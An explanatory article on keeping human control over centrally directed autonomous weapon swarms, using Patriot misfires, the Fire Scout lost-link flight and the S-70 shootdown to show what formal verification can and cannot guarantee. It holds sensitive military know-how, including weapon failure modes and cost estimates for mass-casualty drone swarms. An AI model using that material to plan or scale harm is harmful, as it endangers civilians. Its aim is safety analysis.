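# Loss of control over centrally commanded autonomous weapons, and what formal verification can guarantee

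## Central direction, loss of control and formal verification explained

A centrally directed force is a group of weapons that take their tasks from one operator, one headquarters or one command program. Armed forces are now building such groups from autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. This lets one person direct dozens of vehicles instead of flying one. The danger is loss of control, where the commander's orders, including the order to stop, no longer determine what the weapons do.

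Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system, or its code, meets a specification, which is an exact written statement of what the system must or must not do. It can rule out some failures completely, whereas ordinary testing only makes them less likely. Researchers disagree about whether it could ever guarantee human control over a large autonomous force. Much of that disagreement is about how orders travel through such a force and what exactly anyone has proved about them.

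### How one person commands many weapons

Military drones have traditionally needed at least one operator per aircraft. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising teams of aircraft, cites DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for this baseline and describes two DARPA programmes that departed from it. In CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials with communications offline and GPS unavailable. OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. Nobody can choose routes, resolve collisions and restore radio links for that many vehicles before the situation changes. The human instead states the mission and its limits, handles exceptions and gives authorisation, while the vehicles coordinate their own movements.

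They can do the sorting in several ways. Scharre's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) orders four of them from most to least centralised, and engineering papers such as *Sustainable Air-Ground Integrated Coverage Networks* (2026) still use nearly the same list. "Central direction" means something different in each of the four.

With a central controller, every vehicle sends what it senses to one planner, which assigns each vehicle its own tasks. *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), compares this to air traffic control. Destroying the planner cripples the group, but designers can reduce this weakness with a rule of succession, such as having the robot with the lowest tail number take over.

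In a hierarchy, the commander gives orders to a few squad leaders, which are themselves machines, and they pass the orders down. The group copes better with broken communications, but orders take longer to reach every member as the group grows. The commander also has to trust the layers below the squad leaders.

Voting is a looser arrangement, in which the vehicles exchange messages and settle on a plan by ballot or auction. A human at the centre might choose the target and authorise the attack, while the vehicles decide among themselves which of them carries it out, based on distance and payload.

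Emergent behaviour needs no messages between vehicles. Each one reacts to its neighbours, as starlings do in a flock, and a pattern appears. An enemy therefore has no radio traffic to jam, but UNIDIR notes that even engineers who know exactly how each unit works may find the group's behaviour very hard to predict. Central direction is limited to setting goals, rules and boundaries. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 tiny drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each one. The drones chose their own paths in real time, so the planners had to learn to ask for a box of airspace instead.

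Real forces will probably mix these architectures. UNIDIR treats voting and emergence as methods of coordination that could sit inside any chain of command, so a force can have a single headquarters and still allocate tasks among its vehicles by auction. "Centrally directed" therefore describes where the tasks come from, not how the vehicles organise themselves or how easily anyone can recall them. No single architecture in UNIDIR's comparison ranked best on predictability, resilience and ease of influence all at once. Resilience may make control harder, because a force that can keep fighting after the enemy destroys its headquarters may also keep fighting after its commanders want it to stop.

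### The Autonomous Warfare Command

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, with a target start date of 1 October 2027, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command is a headquarters under a four-star officer, not one computer commanding every weapon.

The Autonomous Warfare Command would be the military's twelfth combatant command, the type of headquarters that directs forces from several services, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Each service will set up a component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command's approved mission is largely about supply. It is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned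 capabilities", according to a memo of 30 November quoted by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The two officials who signed the memo promised a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation in law, but they wrote that the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not provide it.

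US Southern Command already has a smaller body with a confusingly similar name, the SOUTHCOM Autonomous Warfare Command. It launched this command in April 2026 to work with regional allies against cartels and on disaster response, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub unified command*.

American forces also do not yet have large fleets of drones that need no pilots. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) drew on interviews and his own time as an Army aviation officer and found that drone autonomy was improving but still required significant pilot involvement. The Pentagon's single-operator drone software of 2026 is meant to reduce that involvement. It is an orchestrator, software that turns one person's order into coordinated tasks for many vehicles. A single headquarters that buys for every service also makes it more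 likely that many weapons will run the same code and so contain the same mistakes.

### Control as a loop

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that writers on the subject rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, do not count. One of their examples is a delivery company, which does not steer its trucks but is still in control if the parcels arrive on time. Likewise, a commander who lets drones choose their own flight paths is still in control if the drones reliably achieve the commander's goals.

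Chin and colleagues break control into a repeating loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. For a commander and a group of weapons, the loop is easier to follow as four steps: the commander gives an order, software interprets it as tasks, the weapons act, and the commander bases the next order on the reports that come back. Four kinds of failure occur at different points in this loop.

A software defect can cause a failure even when the order is correct and arrives. The code may interpret the order incorrectly, or it may produce a false report, in which case the commander goes on giving orders that fit the report but not the actual battlefield.

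When the software misinterprets an order, it has no defect in the usual sense. It works as its builders designed it to, but gives the order a meaning the commander did not intend.

A coalition is a set of agents whose combined actions cause something their commander did not order, whether or not the agents agreed to do it. The failure occurs in the action step but spans many weapons, and each weapon's own report may look normal.

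A lost link is a break in communication between a vehicle and whoever directs it. Orders stop going out and reports stop coming in, so the control loop between them is broken in both directions. The weapon's smaller onboard control loop keeps running.

Chin and colleagues require more than a working loop. A commander must also be able to reset goals, have enough capacity to deal with what happens in the environment, and have subordinates whose goals align with the higher ones. A commander who loses the link can no longer reset goals. Misread orders and coalitions are failures of alignment. Capacity can run out even when every part works, for instance when one operator receives more alerts than a person can read. Chin and colleagues also insist that control is relative to a level, so a commander can lose control of a drone without losing control of the battle. Their definition is broader than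 loss of control as defined above because it includes failure to reach a goal, as when a general loses a war even though the weapons stayed under control and obeyed every order.

Safety engineers have a more practical way of searching the loop for trouble. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats accidents as failures of control and asks how each control action could turn out to be unsafe. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, list four ways. Applied to a weapon's two most important orders, they look like this:

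| Unsafe control action | Order to fire | Order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | An incoming missile goes unanswered | The attack goes on after the target has surrendered |
| Given when not needed | The weapon attacks a friendly aircraft | The weapon breaks off and leaves troops exposed |
| Given at the wrong time | The strike lands after civilians have walked in | The order arrives after launch |
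| Kept up for the wrong duration | Firing continues after the target is destroyed | The hold lapses and the attack resumes |

Several of these harms come from a weapon that does not fire, so switching off when in doubt is a weaker safety rule for weapons than for machines that are harmless when off. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to cause particular difficulty where humans supervise much faster machines. They also stress that an accident can happen while every component works as designed, a possibility that STPA covers and a search for faulty parts does not. Their study leaves out collusion and other interactions among several AI agents, so it offers little help with coalitions. They concede that no hazard analysis, including STPA, can guarantee to find every hazard.

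### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and lawyers use "meaningful human control" as a standard for how much human involvement the use of force requires. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the term into the debate in 2013. Almost everyone agrees that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not meet the standard, but they disagree about how much more it requires. On stricter readings, the human must understand the target and its surroundings, and have the time and authority to refuse. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must trace back to at least one person who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

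Military doctrine complicates this further, because good commanders delegate. Under NATO's philosophy of mission command, a leader sets the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) questions whether all the principles of mission command apply to machines. The doubt seems fair, because a lieutenant who receives a vague order can guess what the colonel would object to, and a machine may not be able to.

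Meeting the standard is different from avoiding loss of control. An operator who approves a target every five seconds may exercise no meaningful control over the weapons, even if they obey perfectly. A missile that nobody can recall after launch may still satisfy the standard on some readings, if the person who launched it had properly identified the target. A proof that weapons obey commands would therefore settle only part of the legal question, and the standard is worded far too loosely for anyone to prove that a system meets it.

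### A proof about a toy weapon

Suppose a weapon has three states: safe, armed and firing. It also records whether authorisation is on or off. The rule "never fire without authorisation" becomes a specification once someone states it exactly: in every situation the weapon can get into, if it is firing, authorisation is on.

A model is a simplified description of how the weapon behaves. This one starts safe, with authorisation off, and allows six events:

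| Event | Possible when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | safe | armed |
| Authorise | armed | authorisation on |
| Trigger (the targeting software shoots) | armed, authorisation on | firing |
| Burst ends | firing | armed |
| Revoke | any time | authorisation off |
| Disarm | armed | safe, authorisation off |

It looks sound because the trigger works only with authorisation. A tester could run ten thousand attacks in the order arm, authorise, trigger, burst ends, and see no fault.

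Model checking is automatic verification that explores every reachable state of a model. Here the search is short, because three states with authorisation on or off make only six combinations. It finds that the sequence "arm, authorise, trigger, revoke" breaks the rule: the commander withdraws permission in the middle of a burst, and the weapon keeps firing with authorisation off. The model checker prints this sequence as a counterexample. Making "revoke" also end the burst fixes the problem. In the repaired model, only four combinations are reachable, and none of them breaks the rule.

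A test covers only the sequences somebody tried, while a proof covers every possible one. Twenty events, each drawn from six, can form up to 6²⁰ sequences, about 3.7 million billion, which is too many to test. The model checker doesn't need to try each one, because they all lead into the same few states.

Exhaustive search also has a limit, since a hundred of these weapons together have 6¹⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 78 digits. Engineers can shrink such searches, but they can also use a machine-checked proof, in which a person or a program writes out a logical argument and a proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Lean, checks every step. For the toy model, the argument is an induction. At the start the weapon is not firing, so the rule holds. We then assume the rule holds at some moment and check each event. "Trigger" needs authorisation and leaves it on. "Authorise" switches it on. After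 any of the other four events, in the repaired model, the weapon is not firing. So no event can take the weapon from a state that obeys the rule to one that breaks it, and the rule always holds. In the original model, the proof would fail at "revoke".

The same argument applies to any number of weapons, provided each has its own authorisation and no weapon's events alter another's. However, it applies to each weapon separately. If the commander wants no more than ten weapons to fire at once, that is a new specification about the whole group, which the original proof does not cover.

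Research designs for real vehicles contain similar rules. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (2026) represents human authorisation as a token in the software that coordinates drones and ground robots, and a mission cannot proceed without it. The supervisor controls the conditions for acting but does not approve every step.

### Always, until and since

Rules about weapons are mostly rules about time, and ordinary logic has no tenses. Temporal logic adds them. Three of its operators matter most for orders, with p and q standing for any statements:

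- □p, "always p": p is true now and at every later moment.
- p U q, "p until q": q becomes true now or at some later moment, and p is true at every moment before that.
- p S q, "p since q": q was true at some moment, now or earlier, and p has been true at every moment after it, up to and including now.

With → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", the toy's rule becomes

□(firing → authorised)

The formula (¬firing) U authorise uses "until" to express the rule for the first shot, that the weapon must not fire until the order to authorise arrives. By the definition above, the order must eventually arrive, so a commander who never gave it, even for good reason, would violate the formula. For such cases, logicians use a weaker "until" that drops this requirement.

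"Since" looks backwards, and suits orders that somebody may withdraw:

□(firing → (¬revoke S authorise))

Whenever the weapon is firing, it has been authorised to fire and no revocation has followed. A weapon can check this during operation with a single bit of memory, because "p since q" is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p since q" was true a moment ago. The "since" operator is therefore useful for a runtime monitor, a small, checkable program that watches a more complex one during operation and overrides it when a limit is reached.

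Writing the rule this precisely also shows what it leaves out. In the repaired toy model, authorisation stays on when a burst ends, so the weapon can fire repeatedly on one order while both formulas still hold. If the commander meant one burst per order, the specification is wrong even though the proof is correct. The rule should then be □(firing → (¬burst-ends S authorise)), which the toy model violates in five events: arm, authorise, trigger, burst ends, trigger.

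The same difficulty is harder to resolve when the link is lost. If the radio fails while authorisation is on, no revocation can reach the weapon, so the condition "no revocation since the last authorisation" stays true and the weapon can keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. A designer could instead specify that authorisation lapses thirty seconds after the last contact, and prove that the weapon complies, but then anyone with a jammer could disable the weapon by blocking the link.

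## Shared software defects: Patriot air defence in 1991 and 2003

The toy weapon first broke its rule, and after the repair it followed a rule that did not match what the commander wanted. The Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, has had both kinds of failure in war. In 1991 a rounding error made its radar search the wrong place for an incoming missile. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, at least one of which met all of the software's criteria for an enemy missile.

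A Patriot battery is a small, centrally directed force in which one weapons control computer serves a radar and eight launchers. Many batteries run the same program.

### Dhahran, February 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the air base there, did not fire at it. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time. The figures below come from GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

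The Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would be, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, which amounts to multiplying it by one tenth. But a tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form. In binary it is 0.000110011…, with 0011 repeating for ever, and the Patriot's registers held only 24 bits. The errors in GAO's table match a tenth cut off after 23 binary places, which is 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608, or about 0.0999999046. Each tick was therefore about 0.000000095 seconds short.

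The loss grew until someone restarted the system, and Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours. That is 3.6 million ticks:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.34 s

A third of a second matters because of how the radar searches. It first scans its whole beam. When it detects something that could be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The system then processes only a window around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and can engage it.

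| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours. If the 137-metre shift at that point was half the gate's depth, the gate was about 275 metres deep, and after 100 hours it had shifted by two and a half times its own depth. The Scud was outside the gate, so the computer never confirmed a target and the battery never engaged.

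A slow clock alone does not explain the shift. If the program had timed both ends of an interval with the same slow clock, the two errors would have almost cancelled. An error this large suggests that one part of the program calculated time more accurately than another. GAO's account does not cover this difference.

The Army learned of the problem on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, when it received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. It released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned Patriot users about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

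Could a proof have exposed the fault? A proof that treated time as an exact number would have missed it, because the formula was right and only the machine's arithmetic was wrong. The specification had to put a limit on the error in that arithmetic. Let T(n) be the computer's time after n ticks, v the target's speed and d half the depth of the gate. The property is then

□(v × |T(n) − n/10| < d)

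The bars mean the size of the difference, regardless of sign. GAO's figures imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, so with d set to 137 metres, the property fails after about 720,000 ticks, or 20 hours. Anyone attempting the proof would have had to correct the arithmetic or assume that crews restart the system within 20 hours. Either would have helped, because the crew at Dhahran had no such written limit.

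The code failed only when the Army used the Patriot in a way its designers had not planned for, so whether it broke its specification depends on whether the specification covers that use. Engineers designed the Patriot to move around Europe, running for a few hours at each site, and to hit aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph. Scuds flew at about 3,750 mph, and the batteries in Saudi Arabia stayed in place. The property above holds comfortably over a few hours.

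### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

On 22 March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

The battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on their display marked it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) coming directly at them. The battery then sent an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

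The board found several contributing factors. The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of such missile available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power supply fault, and the aircrew had no warning. Procedures existed for flying without IFF, but the crew could follow them only if they knew that theirs had failed.

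The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. It had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all the coalition aircraft used. The inquiry describes the battery's operation as "autonomous", meaning that it was working apart from its headquarters, but people decided to launch the missile.

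The Patriot crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command concluded that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

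The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns. Patriots had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Board's task force cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three weaknesses. The encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust the software, an approach poorly suited to the conditions of the war.

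Much of the mismatch arose because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. In 30 days coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screen would have been friendly aircraft. A crew that trusted the screen would then have been wrong far more often than the error rate suggests. Patriots actually engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so almost one target in five was friendly.

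The task force judged that at least eight of the nine missile engagements had succeeded, and it accepted that a heavy missile attack would require Patriot's automatic operation. It still recommended giving operators more oversight and control. In a centrally directed force, the same setting has to suit both a dense missile attack and a sky full of friendly aircraft, unless someone remembers to change it.

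### Correct code and a bad specification

Even if engineers had proved that the Patriot labels a track as an anti-radiation missile exactly when it meets the stored criteria, the battery would still have shot down the Tornado, which met them all. The inquiry found fault with the criteria and did not report that the computer had misapplied them. The published findings on the F/A-18 do not establish whether the code or the rules were at fault.

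A better specification might be "never classify a friendly aircraft as a missile", but no program can guarantee this from radar tracks and IFF replies alone. If a friendly aircraft with a failed IFF transponder and an enemy missile produce the same readings, the program has to give both the same label, and one label will be wrong. Narrower criteria would make such overlaps rarer, but might also let a real missile through.

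Engineers could prove a conditional statement, such as "if a friendly aircraft answers the IFF query, the system will not classify it as an anti-radiation missile". The British inquiry concluded that a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the classification and the engagement. The Tornado gave no such reply that night, so the guarantee would not have covered it. Verified software agents have the same weakness when they reason correctly from a false belief.

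Operators sometimes don't know that such a condition has failed. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the first jet ejected safely. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) attributes it to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members who speak up when something looks wrong.

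The investigators also found equipment faults, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently in several ways, and its data link with other units had degraded. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. Even so, the investigators held the captain responsible, because the information available to him did not justify firing. They did not find that software alone had caused the shootdown. But when the investigation came out, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board", so ships that had never fired at a friendly aircraft had the same defect.

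A larger incident in March 2026 cannot yet be used as evidence about software. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences for the loss of three American jets before investigators had established the cause. Later press reports, collected by Air Data News, suggested that a Kuwaiti fighter aircraft was responsible.

### One fault in a thousand copies

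Suppose that a commander sends out 1,000 drones on every mission, and that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault that disables it. On average one drone fails per mission. That average is the same whether each drone has its own faults or all of them share one, but the risk is very different:

| | Independent faults | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number disabled per mission | 1 | 1 |
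| Missions with no drone disabled | 37% | 99.9% |
| Missions with ten or more disabled | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Missions with all 1,000 disabled | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

If faults are independent, a commander who sends ten spare drones will almost never run short. Spares don't help against the common fault, because they have it too. A fleet with the common fault also looks safer for a long time, since 999 missions out of 1,000 go perfectly.

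Real forces would have a mixture of shared and independent faults. If only a tenth of each drone's chance of a fault came from shared code, the whole force would fail once in 10,000 missions, which is still vastly more likely than a thousand drones failing independently on the same day.

Shared defects also make testing harder. To be 95 percent confident that a common fault occurs less often than once in 1,000 missions, a tester needs about 3,000 missions without a failure. Flying 1,000 identical drones together counts as only one test of the shared fault, because they will all pass or all fail. A proof has the advantage of holding for every copy of the code under the stated assumptions. Engineers have completed such proofs for some of the system software on military vehicles.

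Systems that share code don't always fail at the same time. The Patriot clock error depended on how long each battery had been running, so a battery that had restarted that morning would have been safe from it. Vehicles that run the same code in the same conditions are more likely to fail together. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computer systems all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. A swarm that launches together, receives the same update and flies into the same jamming seems much closer to the F-22 case than to the Patriot one.

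### Damage before anyone can intervene

Scharre is less concerned about a disabled drone, which is a fairly mild failure, than about weapons that keep working and attack the wrong targets. He measures the risk by "damage potential", the harm a failing weapon could do before a human can correct it. This depends on what the weapon carries, how quickly it attacks, how far it can travel and how long the correction takes. He adds up the damage potential of all the weapons of the same type in operation, because a flaw in one is likely to be in the rest.

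His main comparison is of four anti-radar weapons, all assumed to have the same targeting flaw. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to call it back, but it destroys itself on its first target. The other two are hypothetical reusable drones. One needs a human to approve each target, so the operator can stop after the first bad strike. The other needs no approval and could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

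A rough upper bound on the number of wrong attacks follows from these factors:

wrong attacks ≤ N × min(m, r × t)

Here N is the number of weapons, m is the number of munitions each one carries, r is the number of attacks each can make per minute, and t is the number of minutes before someone stops them. "Min" means the smaller of the two values. If 1,000 drones carry four missiles each, with each drone firing one a minute, and the commander halts them after two minutes, they could have made 2,000 wrong attacks by then. An order to stop makes no difference after four minutes, because the drones have no missiles left.

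Scharre accepts that humans make mistakes too, and that an operator may not notice a failure until after the first bad strike. But he argues that thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, whereas thousands of identical machines might.

The F/A-18 case counts against part of this argument. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake, although they should have provided three separate judgements. Operators with similar displays and the same training to trust them are not independent checks. The 2003 record still fits Scharre's broader point, because each of the two mistakes brought down one aircraft and the batteries did not go on to fire at every friendly jet that came within range.

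Scharre is also pessimistic about removing the faults beforehand. He cites estimates that ordinary software has 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing has in some cases reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at those lower rates it would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA reduced the known errors in its space shuttle code to zero, but that program had only about 500,000 lines and teams of engineers working on it. Scharre concludes that accidents in complex, fast-moving systems are inevitable over a long enough period. That seems right for a whole weapon system, but it may still be possible to prove that a small part of one, such as the code that handles an order to stop, is free of a particular fault.

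### Could a swarm cause a global catastrophe?

The bound above also limits the worst case. If 1,000 drones each carry one charge that kills one person, a total failure kills about 1,000 people. That would be a terrible accident, but a global catastrophe would require a far larger force.

Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, works out how much larger. At the 2018 price of about $30 for a small drone, and assuming that every one reaches and kills its target, enough drones for ten billion people would cost $300 billion before anyone had paid to deliver them. He identifies four main conditions under which swarms could become a global catastrophic risk:

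- Artificial general intelligence arrives late compared with narrower AI and manufacturing. (Otherwise superintelligence becomes the greater danger first.)
- Drones become very cheap, costing less than $10 and perhaps less than $1 each.
- Defences against drones lag behind the drones.
- Countries build swarms as strategic weapons able to kill civilians, as they did with nuclear arsenals.

The drones would also need a range of over 1,000 kilometres, perhaps with larger aircraft carrying them part of the way. Turchin argues that misusing such a force, once it existed, would take very little intelligence, because a program that finds a human, kills them and repeats is only a few lines long. A mistaken command or a hacker could be enough to start the killing. He judges the chance of extinction by this route to be about 1 percent, without calculating it or giving a time period. He concludes that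 drone swarms alone are unlikely to be an existential risk but could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, use a lower threshold of at least one million deaths, across several regions, within a few years at most. They still think autonomous weapons are unlikely to reach it by themselves in the near term. Money may not be the main obstacle. They cite an estimate by Anthony Aguirre that killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. The estimate assumes that drones cost $100 each, that half of them fail, and that delivery doubles the total. At the same rate, a million deaths would take two million drones and $400 million, which many governments could afford.

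Maas and colleagues put more weight on the limits of production. They quote a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, though they concede that civilian manufacturers, which sold around five million drones in 2020, could make it possible to produce millions of attack drones. The forecast predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, where both sides have used small attack drones in far greater numbers, so the limits of production are now less reassuring. Delivering millions of weapons across several regions remains difficult.

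A shared defect could do more harm by starting a war than by killing people directly. Scharre warns that a fully autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis might attack a legitimate military target when nobody had decided to fight. If the same fault made hundreds of drones do this at once, the other side could easily mistake it for a planned attack. Maas and colleagues see a significantly higher risk of global catastrophe when military AI is used in, around or against nuclear forces, and they describe six ways this could make escalation more likely.

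## Lost contact: a US Navy helicopter drone in 2010 and a Russian combat drone in 2024

Operators usually limit the damage from a faulty weapon by ordering it to stop, which they cannot do if the radio link has failed. Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do and the ability to correct it when it does something else. Without a link, operators cannot correct the vehicle, so control depends on the instructions engineers loaded before takeoff and on whether the vehicle follows them. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone lost its link and did not follow its instructions.

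### The Fire Scout flight of 2 August 2010

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed helicopter that weighs about a tonne and a half. On 2 August 2010, one took off on a test flight from the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes later, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The aircraft should then have flown back to base by itself. "That did not happen as planned," a Navy spokesman said, as quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead, it flew 23 miles north and northwest, into the restricted airspace around Washington.

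The operators restored the link by switching to another ground control station, then brought the aircraft home. A Navy spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* that contact was lost for about 20 minutes, while Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) reported more than half an hour. The helicopter was still about 40 miles from Washington and apparently unarmed, according to ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011).

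The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reported that a Navy admiral blamed a "software logic flaw". A command apparently cancelled the aircraft's lost-link routine by arriving just as the routine was about to start.

It is easy to build a toy model with this kind of fault, though the Navy's code may have worked differently. Suppose that a timer starts the return flight once the link has been silent for 30 seconds, that it can do so only once per flight, and that any command from the operator puts the aircraft back on its route. The link falls silent, the timer runs out and the return begins. Then one last command gets through, the aircraft resumes its route, and the link goes dead for good. The timer has already gone off, so nothing starts the return again. The specification would be

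□(silent for 30 seconds → returning)

A model checker would find this sequence quickly, just as it found the revoked authorisation in the toy weapon. Flight tests could easily miss it, because the command has to arrive at almost exactly the wrong moment. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, and the Navy said nothing similar had happened before.

A Pentagon test report for the 2009 fiscal year, *VTUAV (Fire Scout)*, had already warned that the aircraft's main command link "is not reliable". Drones routinely lose contact, and it seldom matters because their standing instructions for a lost link usually work.

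When those instructions failed, the only fallback was another aircraft. In AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010), Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, the head of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, said that commanders could either let the helicopter run out of fuel and hope it crashed in a farmer's field, or shoot it down, perhaps over a populated area. NORAD was about to scramble F-16 fighters when the operators regained control, although Winnefeld said NORAD had not been close to shooting the helicopter down. A US fighter had earlier shot down an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, over Afghanistan when it also failed to follow its safety procedures and was heading for the border.

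### The S-70 over Kostiantynivka

Russia appears to have used the same fallback on 5 October 2024, when an S-70 Okhotnik came down near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. The S-70 is a stealth combat drone that is as big as a fighter jet and weighs more than 20 tonnes.

The wreckage and the videos are solid evidence. The videos show two vapour trails, then a new object speeding from one towards the other, and a flash. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian investigators reached the debris. Photographs of the crash site also show what looks like part of a glide bomb. Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, takes this as a sign that the drone was on a combat mission.

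It is less certain who shot the drone down. Most reports say it was a Russian Su-57 fighter flying with the drone, but Jennings notes that nobody could positively identify the aircraft type from the video. On the day of the shootdown, DefenseMirror's *Russian S-70 “Okhotnik” Heavy Stealth Drone Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2024) also reported a version in which a Ukrainian jet fired the missile. Unnamed Russian defence officials told Russian news channels that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that its accompanying aircraft had shot it down for safety. Neither government had confirmed any of this when the BBC reported on it.

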